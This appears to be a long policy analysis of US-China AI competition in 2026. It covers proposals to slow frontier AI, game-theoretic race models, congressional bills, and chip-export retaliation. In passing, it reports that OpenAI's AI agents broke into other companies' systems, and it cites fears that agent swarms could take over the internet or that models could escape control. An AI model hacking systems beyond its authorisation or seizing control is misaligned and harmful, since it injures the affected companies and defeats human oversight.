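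Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. American advances soon spread, but the lead survives as long as American companies keep making new ones. On the burden of rules, Abiri relies heavily on environmental regulation, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD. The comparison is loose, since a rule that makes an AI company wait before using its best model plainly slows it down. The third assumption is the hardest to defend, because if an American company loses control of a model, China's being behind makes little difference to the victims.

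### Why American companies can't easily spend the national lead

The United States may be seven months ahead of China, but no American company has that large a lead over its domestic competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that stopped for five months to work on safety could fall behind two American competitors while the United States stayed ahead of China.

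*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The companies need the government's help partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

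### How large a lead makes a race safe

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

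A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival, which would imply a high value of *e*.

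Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead of the next team by a gap *d*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then be safe with probability *s* − *d*, so winning is worth that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. This means the leader can be as safe as *d*/*e* without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero once the gap is as large as the enmity.

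The same rule can apply to a leading American lab with two kinds of rival. In this invented example, full precautions would slow the lab by eight months.

| Rival | Months behind | Gap (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second American lab | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Best Chinese lab | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 | 12.5% |

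The American competitor limits how many precautions the leading lab can take because it is much closer behind than the Chinese lab, even though it is less hostile. If the two American labs agreed to take the same precautions, only the Chinese lab would limit them, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Export controls that pushed the Chinese lab back to twelve months behind would not improve safety until the American labs had stopped racing each other.

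The number of teams matters for the same reason. If the teams' capabilities are spread randomly across a fixed range, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a seventh with six. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier.

In this version of the model, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), however, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a larger lead can increase the risk as well as reduce it, because the lagging state may have to gamble to have any chance of winning.

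In a simplified example, the leader takes every precaution and the laggard values the leader's safe victory at 0.4. If the laggard cuts corners, it is more likely to finish first, but its AI then has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if it cuts corners | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners | Chance of disaster |
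|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.61 | None |
| Well behind | 5% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 6% |
| Almost out of the race | 0.1% | 1% | 0.401 | 0.403 | 0.3% |

When the two competitors are level, the laggard has a good chance without gambling. When it is well behind, cutting corners quadruples its chance, so it takes the risk. When it is almost out of the race, it still gambles but wins too rarely to do much harm. A government that starts with pressure hopes to push its rival from level to almost out of the race, but on the way the rival has to pass through being well behind, when it is likely to cut corners.

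Information also affects how much risk the teams take. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the gap can see how much safety it must give up to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that the effect depends on the kind of race. Two states that discover they are level may both speed up, but a state that discovers it is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist.

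### What the models leave out

These models assume that each team's capability is independent of the others', but real followers learn from the leader. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that if Chinese open models owe much of their progress to American ones, a joint slowdown by American labs would also slow Chinese developers and might preserve the American lead. mtslive acknowledges that this is speculative, though it is consistent with the Institute for Progress's estimate that copying removes about half of the lead that American compute should produce. The slowdown would work only if American companies delayed showing their models to outsiders. If they released models on schedule and delayed only the research on their successors, Chinese developers could go on copying.

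Safety work doesn't always make a company lose its lead. Protecting a model's weights from theft makes the lead last longer. Safety methods can also be shared, and Rendall and colleagues argue that joint research would make it more likely that whoever finishes first knows how to control what it has built.

The models also assume that the race has a single end point and that making a system safe takes a fixed amount of work. In practice, nobody knows how many months of testing would make a given AI system safe. If a company delays a release but spends the time making the system more capable, it loses some of its lead without reducing the danger.

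### Amodei's plan for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, he wrote, because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to study how their models work and correct them. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

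His plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

Only the last step requires China's restraint, though Chinese progress limits the others. Amodei accepts that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them, as Kumari explains. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, which he expects to widen the lead over the next three to five years. He would start with narrow agreements with China, such as bans on certain dangerous uses, and might later seek a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He thinks a deal to slow AI development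 substantially would be much harder because cheating would bring such a large advantage.

On 30 November Amodei added proposals for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait and would set capability thresholds that companies couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the essay gives no values for these thresholds.

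Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but it could be half or more of a lead over OpenAI or Google. Two full 90-day waits could use up six of the seven months if China didn't slow down. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

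Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and doubts that China would advance frontier AI much further on its own. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had already said in a June 2026 report that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree.

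Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a rule that slows everyone may protect whoever is in front. Anthropic has also lobbied for weaker rules than its chief executive's essays support. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that came to light in October would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Amodei now says states should be free to go further.

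### OpenAI's limits and the bills in Congress

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Companies would set the standards among themselves, and the plan gives government no specific role.

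A ceiling depends more on Chinese restraint than a delay does. A 90-day delay sets a company back by at most 90 days, and the company can work out beforehand whether its lead is long enough to absorb that. A ceiling lasts until the safeguards are ready, which could take years, and Chinese developers would eventually reach it. American companies would then have to persuade them to stop there too, or give up the ceiling.

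Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The objection matters even more for an agreement with China, because American companies could not see how a Chinese lab had reached its score.

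*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

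All three would regulate American developers without waiting for China to do the same. However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it in January 2027, the limits would begin in July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A permanent ban would immediately protect Americans from superintelligence built by their own companies. It would protect them from superintelligence built elsewhere only if every other capable country adopted the same ban, so it depends on China more than any of the other proposals do.

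### Whether limits at home show good faith or give ground away

A Chinese official who hears an American offer of mutual restraint will compare it with what Washington does at home. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. At a Paris summit that year, Vice President Vance argued that too many rules could destroy the young AI industry, as Abiri recounts. If the United States asked China to limit its training runs while freeing American companies from limits, the official could reasonably conclude that it wanted China to stop advancing. A binding American law would be harder to dismiss, because it would cost American companies money and a president couldn't cancel it as easily as the Commerce Department changes a licence.

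Opponents reply that a country that has already slowed down has nothing left to offer, because China would get the extra time whether or not it did anything in return. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) takes this view and sides with Trump. A version of the Safeguard problem also arises here. If Beijing thinks Americans want AI limits for their own safety, it may expect them to keep the limits anyway and see no need to make concessions in exchange.

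Amodei's September essay proposed an AI slowdown at home and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. So the proposed slowdown did little to soften the Chinese reaction to his request for tighter controls.

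But this was a weak test of whether domestic limits can build trust. The ministry was responding to a company executive's essay, and China has not yet had to respond to an American law that slows American companies. The ministry would probably have condemned any plan that included a chip ban, and the quarrel did not prevent Xi from agreeing to a channel on AI safety the same month.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the government separates precautions worth taking alone from those that work only if both countries adopt them. Protecting weights and testing models for dangerous abilities make Americans safer whatever China does, so they aren't concessions. A long halt to AI research would need China to join, because otherwise China could use it to overtake the United States. Congress could require short waits now and let the regulator shorten them if the American lead fell below, say,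 three months. It could make a longer halt conditional on an agreement with China.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's AI rules offer little reassurance to American officials, who could fairly conclude that Beijing controls what chatbots tell the public far more tightly than what companies build. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before offering services that could influence public opinion, and tell them to uphold "core socialist values". The measures don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore use a powerful model to build its successor, which is the step Amodei wants American companies to delay. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no limit on training.

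Chinese industrial policy can look like a race too, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about putting AI to use. A 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2024 the state set up a third chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). AI Plus aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would more likely concentrate its scarce chips on a few very large training runs.

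Some Chinese companies have goals more ambitious than these plans. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, says his company aims to build AI that matches people at most mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. American executives say similar things, but their statements don't prove that Washington has such a goal. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo traces the idea of a winner-take-all race largely to American policymakers and think tanks. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in such a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

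The public evidence therefore suggests that China is competing hard for the AI industry and that some of its companies want superintelligence, but not that the state has made superintelligence a national goal. Outsiders might not see a secret project, however. The size of China's lag behind America doesn't show whether the state is pursuing superintelligence either, because a country with a tenth of America's compute could be seven months behind whether it was racing as hard as it could or spending little to copy American models.

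The answer affects how much of its lead the United States can safely give up to develop AI more carefully. In Armstrong's model, a follower that feels little enmity toward the leader has little reason to skimp on safety to get ahead. Even a small lead then lets the leader take precautions, unless its conduct raises that enmity.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. American officials could also use the dialogue to ask whether Beijing would extend its rules to models that companies use only for their own research. If China agreed, its labs would face a limit on the work that matters most in a race to superintelligence. If it refused while American companies accepted such a limit, Washington would have better evidence of a race than it has now.

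## Imposing restrictions and meeting retaliation: the United States and China, 2022 to 2026

A government choosing between pressure and talks has to guess how its rival will respond to a restriction. China's responses to American chip controls have changed over four years. In 2022 it filed a trade complaint. In 2025 it withheld magnets until American factories ran short. In November 2026 the United States restricted the rental of computing power three days before the two presidents met, and China threatened countermeasures but did not use the most obvious one.

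### Chips against minerals, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to limit China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rule set out no steps China could take to have it lifted. Biden and Xi then met in Bali, and on 12 December China complained to the World Trade Organization.

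China retaliated faster and more painfully in 2023, as the Netherlands and Japan joined the US controls on chipmaking machines. In May China barred the American memory maker Micron from its critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Dutch government published its export limits, and on 3 July China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, flew to Beijing that week as planned.

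On 17 October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on chip exports, mainly because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just under the old limits. The update also extended the controls to more countries that might pass chips on to China, and added 13 Chinese entities to the blacklist (Hogan Lovells, *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, 2023). Three days later China announced that it would require licences to export graphite, which battery makers need. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco the next month.

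The Biden administration's last big package of export controls came on 2 December 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking machine, and blacklisted 140 entities. According to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the purpose was to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. China replied the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and by checking graphite exports more strictly. Its earlier mineral rules had only required licences, and had applied to sales to every country. New Chinese regulations on goods with military uses, in force since 1 December, provided the legal basis for the ban.

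### Rare earths, tariffs and the Busan truce, 2025

The next round began on 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. On 4 April China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within days the two countries were taxing each other's goods at more than 100 per cent. The United States also imposed its H20 restriction that month.

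Negotiators agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut the tariffs for 90 days, and the Americans expected China to resume magnet exports. The next day the Commerce Department warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, might be breaking American law. China said this undermined the Geneva deal. China was slow to grant magnet export licences, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets, and Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China. The two sides restored the truce in London in June. Washington lifted the software restriction in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing H20 chip sales to China to resume was part of the same bargain over magnets.

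On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. The rule was meant to stop those firms from buying through subsidiaries, and it took effect immediately, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and announced that goods made abroad could need a Chinese licence if they contained even 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi.

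They met anyway, in Busan on 30 October. Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year, and the December 2024 minerals ban until 27 November 2026. The April licensing requirements for seven rare earths stayed in force. According to The Business Times, the truce also rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. Because this was unwritten, each government could decide for itself what counted as a new restriction.

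### Licences, loopholes and smaller quarrels in 2026

In January 2026 the United States relaxed a control without asking China for anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The stated reason was to protect American leadership in AI. Exporters could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory had to test a sample first. Importers would presumably pay a 25 per cent tariff on chips entering the United States for that test, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so the government would receive part of the proceeds.

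Nvidia showed the draft terms to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, according to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported by The Straits Times. Yet none of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting the purchases (Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026)), and by late November Nvidia had stopped H200 shipments to China. The concession had hurt Washington politically at home, although Beijing had not requested it and mostly declined it.

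The Commerce Department took about a year to address a gap it had opened in its own chip controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce Biden's worldwide licensing rule. According to McGuire, this left the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies free to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips without a licence. The department issued guidance against these unlicensed purchases on 31 May 2026, but did not make data centres switch off the chips they already had (The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*).

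The June order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models is hard to count as part of the exchange with China, because it applied to foreigners everywhere. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

By the summer of 2026, the American telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security had imposed a series of measures against Chinese companies. In early August, China responded by tightening controls on drone parts bound for the United States, suspending some factory inspections by American certifiers and penalising six American entities. Its commerce ministry called this response "generally restrained" and warned that new restrictions would bring more countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Xi still went to Washington in September. On 23 September, the two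 governments extended the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported.

On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using one through a website or an app, and they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The list is still a draft. Until a final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The draft can't have been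 a response to the American rule on rented computing, which appeared a month later.

### The rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department released that rule on Monday 16 November, and it took effect that Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from getting round the existing chip controls by renting chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold, close to the usual estimate of 750. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Unless officials raise the threshold, it will allow fewer chips with each generation.

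Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes how the rule deals with the obvious ways around it. Sites that pool their computing count as one data centre. A Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Beijing company is treated as the Beijing company. Changing a data centre's customers after it has bought the chips can itself require a licence. If a data centre won't tell its supplier who owns those customers, the supplier must assume the rule covers the owners unless it can resolve the doubt.

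If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, none is near the threshold, but together they exceed it. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, finds that the text doesn't settle whether to count each customer separately or all of them together.

The rule also requires licences for nearly all advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. According to Legal 500, exports to about 40 countries already needed licences.

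Chinese companies can still rent from data centres inside the United States. They can also use foreign data centres for systems that only recommend products or content, which matters to firms such as ByteDance. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

### China's reply, and what has happened since

China's foreign and commerce ministries both replied within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", but it asked for consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

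Xi then met Trump at the airport with a hug. The summit on 19 November produced a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control but set no date for the $30 billion of tariff cuts, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The summit didn't extend the truce either.

Five days later, on 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to expire on 27 November, to 27 January 2027. This is better evidence of how China responded to the American rule, because it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the general licensing rules remain, as does a separate ban on exports to American military users. China had also extended its tariff suspension on 9 November, but that was a week before the American rule, so it does not show how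 China responded.

Washington kept adding measures. On 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. On 25 November, after an investigation into excess factory capacity, it proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and said the rate could double if trade talks failed. The 20 per cent rate is within the terms of the truce. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* reports that Washington hasn't said what would trigger the 40 per cent rate, although an official said it could apply if Beijing broke last year's deal.

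China's commerce ministry condemned the tariffs and reserved the right to respond. But it also noted that Washington had exempted the goods covered by the $30 billion arrangement, and urged it to bring the arrangement's cuts into force soon, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

On 30 November China imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, citing national security. Hours later three American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). The robot controls could be a delayed response to the November rule, though Beijing hasn't described them that way and they apply to every country.

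Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Another would push allied makers of chipmaking machines to follow American limits, and the third would require a way to track chips sent abroad. If the bills pass, a president will find it harder to offer Beijing relief.

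Several deadlines fall close together.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet |
| 5 January 2027 | Public comments close on the proposed tariffs |
| 10 January | The trade truce expires |
| 18 January | Public comments close on the rule on rented computing |
| 25 January | The tariff hearing begins |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the minerals ban ends |
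| 17 February | Data centres already serving Chinese customers need licences |

China's suspension of the ban therefore ends three weeks before the American rule reaches most of the computing that Chinese companies already rent. Beijing held back before those companies had felt the rule's full effect. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said the response would depend on how much Chinese companies are harmed and China still had "many options" (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026)).

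### When restrictions have derailed talks

No meeting between the two presidents since 2022 has fallen through because of an export restriction. The October 2022 controls came five weeks before the Bali meeting, the October 2023 update four weeks before San Francisco, and the November 2026 rule three days before Shenzhen. The subsidiaries rule of September 2025 came closest to stopping one, but that meeting took place on time. Chinese restrictions haven't stopped visits either, as Yellen's trip showed. Senior contacts have usually broken off for other reasons. The United States postponed its secretary of state's trip in February 2023 over a Chinese balloon, and China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

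The Shenzhen summit went ahead, but the two sides neither extended the truce nor set a start date for the tariff cuts. The new rule may have been the reason, or they may have been saving both steps for Miami. Expectations were already low before the rule appeared.

Restrictions have done more damage when imposed just after an agreement. The Huawei warning came one day after Geneva, and the truce was in trouble within three weeks. The subsidiaries rule came two weeks after Madrid and set off the worst confrontation of the year. In both cases Chinese officials could tell their superiors that the Americans had made a deal and then circumvented it. A restriction imposed before talks worsens the other side's starting position, but one imposed after a deal also makes it harder to win support for the next one.

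The timing of a restriction seems to be only part of the explanation. The November rule came during the truce, and China said it broke the truce, but so far the rule has not had the same effect.

### Whether retaliation won concessions

China's 2023 licensing rules for mineral exports won no visible concessions from Washington, which tightened its chip controls that October and again in December 2024. China then banned the mineral exports to the United States outright, but this also failed to reverse the controls, although China makes 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium. Users need fairly small amounts of these metals, and many had stocks. Reuters also found in July 2025 that antimony was reaching the United States in unusual quantities through Thailand and Mexico, much as chips reach China through other countries.

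Rare earths worked much better. Carmakers hold few spare magnets and can't build a car without them, so a shortage reached American factories within weeks. China got the software restriction lifted in July 2025 and the subsidiaries rule suspended that November. The United States bargained the same way, and China resumed magnet licences partly to get the software back.

China mostly won relief from recent restrictions. The software restriction had lasted about five weeks and the subsidiaries rule about six, while the main controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed, with the partial exceptions of the H20 and H200. Companies and officials had not yet built plans around the newer rules, and Washington could drop them without admitting that its whole policy was wrong. This gives a government that wants to bargain a reason to offer to trade away a new restriction early, but it also tempts that government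 to invent restrictions in order to give them up, as American officials did with weapons in the 1970s.

Retaliation also gives other countries a reason to rely less on China. From 1 January 2027 American law bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese rare earth magnets, and Trump used a summit with India, Australia and Japan on 17 November to promote mineral deals that would reduce their dependence on any one supplier. If those efforts succeed, restricting rare earth exports, China's strongest means of retaliation, will become less effective because buyers will have other suppliers, and American restrictions on chips may weaken for the same reason.

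### Whether size or surprise predicts the reply

| Move | Chinese reply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on chips and machines, 7 October 2022 | Trade complaint | 66 days |
| Dutch limits on machines, 30 June 2023 | Gallium and germanium licences | 3 days |
| Wider US chip limits, 17 October 2023 | Graphite licences | 3 days |
| US memory controls and 140 listings, 2 December 2024 | Minerals ban on the United States | 1 day |
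| US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| US subsidiaries rule, 29 September 2025 | Five more rare earths, and controls on goods made abroad | 10 days |
| US rule on rented computing, 16 November 2026 | Threat the next day, minerals ban still suspended | No clear reply by early December |

The size of a US restriction and the surprise it caused are both poor predictors of China's response. The October 2022 controls were the biggest change and shocked the industry, yet China's response to them was the mildest. Newspapers had reported on the December 2024 package for months beforehand, and China still responded within a day. The subsidiaries rule fits both explanations, because it was sudden and reached thousands of companies, but the November 2026 rule was also large and came with three days' notice.

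The speed of a reply mostly reflects preparation. No ministry can design a licensing system for graphite in three days, so China must have had the measure ready and waited for an occasion to use it. It had few such measures in 2022, but by October 2025 it had a full set, including one copied from the American rule on foreign-made chips. Its replies may have grown more severe over those three years because it had more measures available, rather than because it was angrier.

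The later cases fit better with the idea that China retaliates less when it has more to lose. In December 2024 it had little to lose, because Biden was leaving office in seven weeks and Trump was already promising tariffs. In November 2026 it had a truce that kept tariffs down, a friendly president to deal with and another summit a month away. But it also had a truce and an upcoming summit in October 2025, and it still retaliated hard. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly when one case isn't finished.

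### Tariffs, scandal, elections and divided governments

Tariffs are the main reason the record is hard to interpret. China imposed its first rare earth controls in response to a tariff, not a chip rule, and the truces of 2025 settled both kinds of dispute together. Nobody can say how much the decision to allow H20 sales again was a concession in exchange for magnets and how much it resulted from Nvidia's lobbying. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, so he is now rebuilding them under another law. That gave him another reason to seem tough in November.

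The November rule also came during a scandal. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a Chinese asset. China denies that she is a spy. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, four days before the rule, and returned on 23 November after Trump lobbied the board. China extended its suspension of the minerals ban the next day. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks announcing the extension early may have been a message to Trump, since Jensen Huang's return showed that the president still believed in selling China technology. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University disagrees. He thinks Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and saving its retaliation in case the next chip measure goes further.

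Domestic politics pushed the two governments in opposite directions. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and promised to investigate the chip approvals, which gave the administration a motive to act before they did. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, which gives him a reason to keep relations with Washington calm.

Neither government is a single actor. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Lutnick had resisted tighter rules on rented computing. Bessent, who pushed hardest for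 the restriction, also leads the trade talks with China, so he had to face the Chinese about it. Zhou said that Beijing was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted.

China may also benefit from waiting because American pressure has often faded. Frankel argues in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick* that Trump is rarely firm with China for more than a few weeks, and gives examples from as early as 2018, when Trump worked to lift a ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. If Chinese officials believe this, their restraint in November shows only that they expect the rule to weaken, and they will respond differently if BIS starts refusing licences.

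### Preparing for the reply

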